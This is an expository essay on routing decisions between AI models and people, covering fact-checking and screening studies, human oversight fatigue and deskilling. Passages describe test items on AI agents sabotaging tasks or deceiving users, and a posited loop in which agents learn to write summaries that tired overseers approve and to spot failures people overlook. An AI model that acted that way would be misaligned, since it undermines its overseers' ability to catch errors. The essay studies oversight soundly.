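Suppose a publisher wants to decide whether a person or its model should fact-check each sentence. It runs the model 50 times on each one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so different runs can reach different verdicts. The most common verdict becomes the model's answer, and the share of runs that reached it becomes the confidence score. If 33 of the 50 runs rate a sentence true, the answer is "true" with a score of 66%.

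That score can't yet be read as the probability that the model is right, because if the model misreads a source the same way on every run, its answers will all agree and still be wrong. The publisher therefore calibrates the score on 1,000 sentences with known answers by counting how often the model was right at each level of agreement. It also has its staff rate the same sentences. The results below are invented for illustration.

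| Runs that agree | Sentences | Model right | Staff right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 600 | 96% | 84% |
| 75–89% | 200 | 85% | 80% |
| 60–74% | 120 | 70% | 75% |
| Under 60% | 80 | 55% | 70% |

Staff did better than the model wherever fewer than 75% of the runs agreed, so the publisher sets the threshold at 75% and sends every sentence below it to staff. The model alone gets 874 of the 1,000 sentences right, the staff alone 810 and the router 892. Because the publisher chose the threshold that worked best on these sentences, part of the gain may be luck. The publisher should test the router on new sentences before relying on it.

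The gain depends as much on the staff's accuracy as on the model's score. If the staff had been right on only half of the sentences in the last two rows, handing them those sentences would have lost 28 correct verdicts, even with the model's score just as well calibrated.

### A gain on fact-checking

Jain and colleagues built a router of this kind for their fact-checking model. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer. The model ran 50 times on each sentence, and a program discarded runs with formatting faults, leaving about 33 per sentence.

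The model could also have rated a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", but its overall verdict on these sentences was always "accurate" or "inaccurate". Disagreement between runs was therefore the main sign that it was guessing.

The 475 human raters were recruited online and could search the web but had no help from the AI. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of the five or six ratings for each sentence raised this to 80.6%, compared with 87.7% for the model.

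The router kept the model's verdict if more than 62% of the runs agreed and sent the other 280 sentences to people. The model was right on 60.5% of these and the pooled raters on 71.3%, so using the raters' verdicts produced about 30 more correct answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. At about 25 sentences an hour per rater, this took roughly 60 hours of rater time, or two hours for each additional correct verdict.

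Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the model, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular threshold.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. This was a hard test because the AI was less accurate than the raters on those sentences. Nine groups of raters each saw a different part or version of the AI's output, and a tenth group worked without AI help.

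Accuracy rose significantly only when raters saw the model's search results and the quotations it had picked out, without its reasoning, verdict or confidence. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters. When the model's verdict was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw the evidence did no worse than unaided raters. A model can find the right web page and misread it, and a person who sees only the page may still read it correctly.

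Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict as well were right 86% of the time when the model was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Another group saw one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". The arguments neither misled nor helped them, perhaps because there was so much text that they ignored it.

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only version with more people to get enough ratings to pool. The pooled raters were now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the router's overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to this result, because many of the raters had taken part in the earlier experiments.

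A later round suggests that practice mattered a good deal. Individual unaided raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and a router using their pooled verdicts reached 90.3%. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than giving them no help.

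Bonuses helped raters less than practice did. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. This didn't significantly raise overall accuracy on the routed sentences, and raters who saw the model's verdict still followed it too often when it was wrong. A publisher that uses this kind of help should therefore test it again after its staff have had a few months of experience, and reset the threshold if they now outperform the model on more sentences.

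### Smaller gains on more varied questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on eight kinds of task. Their 1,586 questions covered graduate-level science, logic puzzles, long stories, facts that people could look up, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. At least three people recruited online also answered each question.

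Xu and colleagues set their thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952. The model was right on 68.9% of these and the pooled people on 49.9%. The best router reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, or about four questions. They estimate that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain could easily be zero. The routers left at least 93% of the questions with the model.

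Better routing could have raised accuracy only by a limited amount, since people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions. The people were not experts, and a chemist might have corrected more of the model's chemistry errors.

Shi and colleagues tested routers under more favorable conditions. Their human committees were almost as accurate as Sonnet, and a perfect router would have added nearly 13 percentage points to Sonnet's accuracy. They had 416 raters and kept 3,163 of their questions for testing. They tried four confidence signals, including stated confidence and agreement across five runs, with and without calibration, and several rules for choosing between the committee's answer and Sonnet's.

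Across 260 combinations of dataset, signal, calibration and human–model pairing, the routers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model on each dataset. This is a poor result, because Shi and colleagues favored the routers by picking the best rule for each combination after seeing the test scores. However, the average gives a dataset of 58 questions the same weight as one of more than 1,200. When they pooled all the test questions, their best router for Sonnet and unaided people beat Sonnet by about one point, while a perfect router would have beaten it by twelve.

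| Experiment | Questions tested | People, pooled | AI | Best router, unaided people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 1,918 | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) | 3,163 | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% |

The router in the last row also used the person's confidence, so a person had to answer every question first. It could improve accuracy a little, but it saved no human time.

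In all three experiments, routing helped on factual questions that people can look up. On the 240 test questions of this kind in Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet was right 81.2% of the time, people 80.4%, and the best router 86.2%. Xu and colleagues' router gained 1.6 points on similar questions, or only three more correct answers. The gain depends on the model. Gemini was right on 89.2% of Shi and colleagues' 240 questions, and routing added at most 0.4 points. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than those used in all three experiments and would probably leave people even fewer errors to correct.

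### Hard questions and confident errors

Questions on which a model has low confidence are often hard for everyone. Xu and colleagues examined the questions in each dataset on which the model was least confident. The model got 37.7% of these right and the pooled people got 35.2%, so sending them all to people would have lowered accuracy slightly. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, however, people beat the model by nearly 11 points on the uncertain sentences. This difference makes sense because a person can settle a doubtful claim about strawberries with a quick search, but a layperson still lacks the knowledge to solve an organic chemistry problem that the model is unsure about.

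On some tasks, confidence didn't show where the model was weak. Across all of Xu and colleagues' questions, the best confidence signal scored 0.81 at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the questions about deception, all 39 signals they tried scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. In one of these datasets, the model had to judge whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task. It was right only 59% of the time but remained highly confident. Calibration can't fix this, because it doesn't make confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

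Running a model repeatedly doesn't reveal an error that it makes every time. One of Shi and colleagues' datasets asks whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it. People correctly refused 48 clearly specified dangerous plans that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. One of the routers missed most of this human advantage because it treated three people who all agreed and a model that gave the same answer five times as equally confident, and it gave ties to the model. On dangerous plans, this blocked 39 corrections to Sonnet's answers.

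The same weakness appeared across the datasets on robot safety and deception. There, this router and two versions of a router based on the question's content all missed the same cases, about 59% of those in which a person could have corrected the model. On the other five datasets, the cases missed by all three made up only 3 or 4%.

The content router was an attempt to assign questions without using confidence. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people detected deception involving social manipulation, such as an assistant coaxing a user to find a researcher's email address, while the model detected deception involving technical threats, such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues wrote patterns like these into instructions for a language model, which read each question and assigned it to a person or the AI. On average, this worked no better than using the AI alone.

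The instructions, which sent mechanical tasks to people and formal reasoning to the AI, were also hard to apply consistently. When Shi and colleagues added a few worked examples, the router changed its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles because it now described the same puzzles differently. The patterns came from a different set of questions, so rules that an organisation derives from its own cases might work better.

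Sending the doubtful cases to a second model wouldn't solve the problem, because Sonnet's errors overlap more with Gemini's than with people's. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did.

Random audits like the insurer's can find confident errors that a confidence router misses. If an audit shows that the model confidently accepts dangerous robot plans, the organisation can send all such plans to people, whatever the model's confidence score.

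### When help spoils the second opinion

Routing works only if people and the model make different mistakes, and AI advice can remove that difference. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence score. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

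| Help | People right overall, without and with help | People right where the model was wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Question divided up by Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

The help changed people's overall accuracy little. It made them more accurate where the model was right, by 7.3 and 11.5 points, but less accurate where the model was wrong. The gains add little because a good router already keeps the model's answer in most of the cases where it is right. The losses matter more because, when the model is wrong, sending the case to a person helps only if that person disagrees with the model.

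In one case, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips. It then told its manager about the tips, so the right verdict was that the message was not deceptive. All three unaided raters said so. All three raters who saw Sonnet's possible answers called the message deceptive, although none was very confident. Sonnet was unsure enough that a router would have sent this case to people. That would have been the right choice, but showing those people Sonnet's possible answers would then have led them to the wrong verdict.

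Offering raters several answers was meant to prevent this kind of deference, but they seldom used the alternatives well. In the deception dataset that included the trading agent, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer was Sonnet's top one, so the reasons given for it may have been more persuasive. The questions that were divided into parts left people little to do. In a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

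As far as their records show, Shi and colleagues didn't assign raters to the groups at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the fall. Xu and colleagues found a milder pattern. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and made no significant difference on questions it got wrong.

Dividing up a question can remove the judgment that people were supposed to make. In one of Xu and colleagues' conversations, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model that divided up the task produced ten questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. With this kind of help, the final answers to all 17 deception questions in the test were wrong.

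An organisation that routes cases should therefore be careful about what it shows the people who receive them. It could reasonably start with the search results and quotations that helped Jain and colleagues' raters. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgment before they see any advice. They recommend testing both methods on cases where the model is confidently wrong, which a confidence router would otherwise leave to the model.

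### Routing in breast screening

Medicine offers more encouraging results, partly because a hospital can learn from very many similar cases. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described CoDoC, a system that learns from past scans for which it has the AI's score, the doctors' decision and the eventual diagnosis. It finds the ranges of scores in which doctors are more reliable than the AI and sends new scans in those ranges to doctors. This avoids assuming that people do better whenever the AI is unsure.

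On past scans from a British breast screening programme, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers and cut the doctors' work by 66%. But the study, like Raghu and colleagues' experiment with eye photographs, relied on decisions that doctors had already made.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a different kind of routing on women attending screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or screening with AI.

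In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Every scan therefore had a human reader, and the AI decided only whether to add a second. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also gave the radiologists decision support, so the arrangement combined routing with advice.

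*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist. That averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a 45% reduction. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a measured reduction of 44.2% and also gives the figures for cancers found at screening.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
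| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The second row counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They are the best available measure of what screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AusDoc's headline is too strong. The trial aimed to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher, and it did. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 compared with 89) or large (38 compared with 48), though Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptive.

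The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the additional cancers found at screening. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment.

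The expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes a more favourable view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could help settle the question, because if the AI found dangerous cancers early, doctors should find fewer advanced ones in those women later.

Routing scans in MASAI was easier than the routing that Xu and Shi tested, because the score only had to identify scans likely to show cancer, where a second reader has the most to find, rather than predict whether the AI or the radiologist would be wrong. A radiologist read every scan, so they could still see a tumour if the software confidently gave the scan a low score. This limited the reduction in readings to 44%, compared with 66% for CoDoC.

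The trial compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, and had no group in which the AI read scans alone. It therefore shows an improvement on existing practice, but not whether the remaining radiologist improved on what the AI would have done alone. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, also tested the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. The AI alone found 2% fewer than the two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more.

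## How handing over work changes the people who remain

An organisation sets up a router based on how accurate people were when they did the whole job. Once the router is running, they do only part of it, and their accuracy on that part can change. In the invented example of the publisher, staff took the 200 sentences on which the model's runs agreed least and got 18 more verdicts right than the model would have. If their accuracy on those sentences falls by six percentage points, the gain shrinks to 6. They are then slightly worse than the model on the 120 sentences where 60 to 74% of the runs agreed. The publisher should stop sending them those sentences, but it will only know this if it measures their accuracy again.

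### Hard cases with little practice

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* how automation can leave the operators of industrial plants less able to do what remains of their job. Designers automate what they can and leave the operators the rest, which is often the hardest part. Operators who mostly watch the controls get little practice at using them. When they take over, they may overcorrect and then struggle to tell whether the plant or their correction caused the next swing. They also tend to take over because something has gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

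Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. The most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never step in.

This argument rests on plant experience and earlier studies rather than a test, and it fits some arrangements better than others. An engineer who steps in only when the online shop's agent fails is in much the same position as a plant operator. But an insurance handler who receives every claim with a handwritten receipt gets plenty of practice at those, perhaps more than before. Her skill with the printed receipts she no longer sees is more likely to fade, and she would need it if the insurer ever had to switch the model off.

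### Losing track of the situation

Someone who takes over also has to know what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who suddenly takes over from automation hasn't had that time and must make decisions with very little information.

The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues gave mixed results on whether automation weakens situation awareness. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots' manual flying skills were largely intact but that automation had weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If the same holds for software, an engineer who supervises a coding agent may still write good code but be slow to work out why the agent's code fails.

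### Complacency when errors are rare

According to the studies Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, a 1993 paper by Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues, tested how an automated system's reliability affects how well people monitor it. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation. For some, the automated system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. People noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant.

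Rarity can also make people miss things when they have no machine to rely on. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, although they knew the proportion. A majority vote of seven students did no better, because they all leaned towards "healthy".

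These results suggest that people will catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves. The person and model together can still let fewer errors through. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 100 changes and an engineer catches seven, so three get through. If a better agent makes two errors in 100 changes and the engineer catches one, only one gets through. But the engineer now reads 100 changes to catch one error instead of seven, and that time may be better spent elsewhere.

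Errors are especially easy to miss when nothing draws attention to them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people on programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was correct, visibly failed a check, or contained a defect that passed every check. Participants were often very confident while missing these silent defects, and many ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem. A visible failure made them more careful, but apparently not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit what people reported in interviews before the experiment, where one described how an invented citation "snapped me out of it".

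### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission requests. This figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the requested commands are probably safe.

The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence because every tester received one clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of the drop may have occurred because people who approve quickly reach 50 requests sooner, so they may be overrepresented in the later group. Even the early refusal rate was low, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

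People seem to pay more attention to requests that call for real judgment. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans probably need correcting more often than commands do, but the gap suggests that a team could make better use of its engineers by asking them about fewer, larger decisions.

Alerts can have a similar effect within a single day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 bowel examinations at a Montreal hospital, 880 of them with AI that marks suspicious growths. With AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 49.9% of their first three examinations of the day and in 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rates were 39.4% and 40.9%. The AI's advantage therefore disappeared after the first three examinations. We can't tell from the data whether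 alerts caused the decline, but ordinary tiredness should have affected the unaided examinations too.

### Skill loss among endoscopists

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken professionals' unaided work also comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Because the centres used the AI only on some days, the study could compare unaided examinations from before and after its introduction.

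The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are unlikely to have lost their skill in three months, especially as they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less focused and motivated without it. That would be a change in attention, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

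The AI may not have caused the fall in the detection rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Different patients or busier doctors could have lowered the rate. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change. The fall was largest at the centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck.

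Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
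|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Poland, even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced. That difference could be chance, but it is another hint that the patients or the workload had changed. In Norway, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss like the Polish one.

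Both studies could also be right. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the AI is removed. The AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, who may have had little reason to rely on it.

There is little evidence beyond these two studies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviewed the research on AI and clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, but the doctors may have improved for other reasons over such a long period.

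Even less is known about doctors who learn with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, linked such training to better performance later, but they studied only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials involving 3,158 patients and still identifies how doctors later perform without AI as the priority question for research.

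### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026), a position paper, argues that these effects make human oversight of AI agents undermine itself, which it sums up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, so people have to supervise it while it works. They must pursue their own goal, approve actions and follow plans and results that arrive faster than they can read them. The paper argues that prolonged use of AI also weakens the attention, critical judgment and specialist knowledge that supervision requires.

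They then describe how the damage could spread to the AI. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it. Training on these approvals would favour agents that write such summaries, and their users would then check even less. An agent might also learn which failures people often overlook.

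The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. There is good support, including the approval data, for its claim that people often supervise agents badly, but its claim that supervision itself causes a lasting decline goes further than the evidence. Much of that evidence comes from older automation, self-reports, or people who used AI for their own work. One study it cites measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but Margondai and colleagues note that the study had 54 participants and that a published comment has documented problems with its analysis. To test directly whether supervision causes a lasting decline, researchers would have to measure people's unaided work before and after months of supervising agents.

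Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". Epping and colleagues' work supports one link in it, that human bias can pass into a model. They trained image classifiers on people's labels and found that correcting the labels for people's reluctance to report cancerous cells made the classifiers better at detecting those cells. This doesn't show that approvals from tired users have made any agent better at winning approval. Developers can weaken the loop by independently checking a sample of approved work before training on it. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models. This gives people less chance to correct the models, but it also means that fewer careless human approvals enter training.

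### Evidence against a general loss of skill

Studies of earlier technologies don't show a general decline in people's abilities. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Two other meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills.

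This evidence makes sweeping claims about mental decline less plausible, but it is weak evidence about any particular job. Healthier people may simply use more technology, and a person can stay mentally sharp while getting worse at reading scans. Students with calculators also had teachers and exercises, which an engineer approving an agent's work usually lacks. Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that generative AI differs from earlier tools because it can take over reasoning and writing as well as storage and arithmetic.

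People can even improve while working with AI, as the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study seem to have done with practice. They still searched for evidence and reached their own verdicts, whereas someone who approves finished work may do neither. Whether people improve probably depends more on how much judgment they still exercise than on whether AI is present.

### Practice without AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was impractical, giving them time on a simulator. The experiment with ten minutes of manual work supports this, but only over less than an hour. Such practice may not be enough, because in the Polish study regular days without AI didn't prevent the fall in detection. Researchers still need to test how much unaided work preserves a skill over years.

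Unaided work also costs money when the model is more accurate, but an organisation can estimate how much. In the insurer's study, errors on claims with printed receipts cost about $16 per claim when the model decided and $40 when a handler did. Giving handlers 100 of these claims a month for practice would cost about $2,400 in additional errors, plus their time. Handlers can also practise on the claims they already decide independently for the insurer's audit. The pilots' results suggest that engineers should practise diagnosis as well as writing code.

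### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking people to record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer is meant to stop the answer from shaping it. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) makes a mathematical case for this in safety engineering, where people list the ways a machine could cause harm. An engineer who reads an AI's list first may think only of similar hazards, spend most of the time checking the list, and drop ideas that aren't on it. Each effect reduces what the previous ones have left of the engineer's own contribution.

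Suppose an engineer alone would find 60% of a robot's hazards and an AI 50%, and that their findings are independent. If they work separately and combine their lists, they find 80%. If the engineer reads the AI's list first and the three effects multiply the engineer's ability by 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8, the engineer finds about 15% of the hazards. Together they find 58%, fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

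Siddique estimated the size of such effects from other research and didn't test the theory on engineers. The benefit also depends on being able to combine two lists. On a yes-or-no question, someone still has to choose between conflicting answers. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians answered before seeing the AI's choice, but wrong advice with a convincing citation still often changed their minds. Answering first records what the person thought and keeps them practising, but it doesn't guarantee a better final decision.

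### Planted errors, breaks and fewer requests

A team can plant known errors among an agent's outputs, as the online shop's team leader did. Epping and colleagues tested a related method in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. The platform mixed in other images with known answers and told people whether they had judged those correctly. When half of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. They became more willing to report a cancerous cell, so the method best suits work where a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

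Planting errors is the best-tested remedy for rare errors, though labelling cells is much simpler than supervising an agent. It also takes time, because if one in 100 of an agent's changes is wrong and a team wants its engineers to see an error in every ten changes, it has to plant about ten errors for every 100 real changes. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would destroy operators' trust in it. The team can reduce that risk by telling engineers that it plants errors and revealing each one after they decide. It also has to make sure a planted error never reaches the live site.

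Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people take breaks and rotate between tasks, or between aided and unaided versions of the same task. The Montreal figures make this plausible, since AI helped only in the first few examinations of the day, but the hospital didn't test rotation. A trial could compare doctors who use AI all day with doctors who use it for three patients at a time.

Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. This added confidence could make oversight worse if it led people to check less.

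Another option is to ask people for fewer approvals. Anthropic examined coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their mode, so the two groups may have done different work. But the result agrees with the experiment on dangerous commands, and together they are a good reason not to have people review routine commands one by one.

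### Designing the human role first

All these remedies try to repair a job after automation has changed it. In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) propose designing the person's role before the interface. A team first observes how people really do the task and what they need to know. For each possible AI function, it then rates the job that would remain as low, medium or high on two criteria: whether people would still regularly use the knowledge they need, and whether they could still learn from experience. The team changes the division of work until the human role is acceptable, and only then designs how the person and the AI will work together.

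One example is a fictional company that prepares quotations for heating and ventilation systems. If AI analysed the data from past projects and wrote the requirements, the planners would lose the knowledge they need to check its work. In the final division of work, the planners therefore analyse the data themselves and come up with possible systems, and the AI supplies evidence for and against each one.

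Zinsli and colleagues demonstrate the method only on this example, so whether it preserves skill is unknown. The method can also leave part of the original problem unsolved. The company wanted AI partly because its staff couldn't make use of so many old quotations, and the final design still leaves that work to them. A company in this position could first try both designs on a few dozen quotations and count the errors that planners catch with each.

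## Reasons other than accuracy for keeping a decision human

The heating company had its planners keep doing the data analysis so that they could still catch the AI's mistakes. That reason weakens as the mistakes become rarer. Other reasons for leaving a decision with people don't depend on who is right more often, so they could apply even when a model outperforms everyone.

### What people want and what they may demand

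An investigator can check whether an insurance customer's suitcase was lost. The choice between paying her cash and replacing the suitcase depends on what she wants. No investigation can settle whether the insurer may refuse to pay because she has no receipt for a ten-year-old suitcase, since that depends on what people may fairly demand of each other.

The rule that compares expected losses needs a right answer to count errors against. An investigation supplies one for the lost suitcase, and the customer can supply one for her own wishes. For the receipt, there is no right answer until somebody with authority sets a standard. Many decisions combine these kinds of questions. A judge sentencing a burglar considers both how likely the burglar is to reoffend and how much punishment burglary deserves, and researchers can check only the first against later events.

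Jain and colleagues argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences. They add that values keep changing, so AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

The argument is sound when the person deciding is the one whose preference is in question. If the customer wants cash, a model that predicted a suitcase is wrong, however many other customers it has learned from. She may be relying on a mistaken belief, such as that the cash will arrive sooner, but a model can correct that and still let her choose.

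This argument doesn't extend to people who decide for someone else. A claims handler who guesses what a customer wants is making a prediction, and the insurer can check the handler's predictions and a model's against what customers say. The same is true of paid raters who judge a model's answers. A rater is the authority on which answer she prefers, but a developer usually wants to know what its users prefer, and she may be wrong about that. A town official may know less about residents' wishes than a model trained on a survey of them. The official's right to decide comes from an election or a legal appointment, not from better knowledge. The argument therefore supports asking the people affected, but it gives no reason to prefer other humans to a model.

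### Someone to answer for the decision

Accountability means that somebody has to explain a decision and face the consequences if it was wrong. A model can produce an explanation, but a court can't usefully fine it or send it to prison. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) considers it reasonable to hold people responsible, because holding a machine responsible does less for justice and the public good.

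A person can be accountable for a decision without making it. An insurer can pay for its model's mistakes, as manufacturers pay for faulty products, and a director can explain in court why the company chose that model. Accountability is therefore a good reason to name a responsible person or company, but a weaker reason to have a person decide every case.

Naming the wrong person as responsible can also do harm. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest operator similarly protects the technology's reputation, but it harms the operator.

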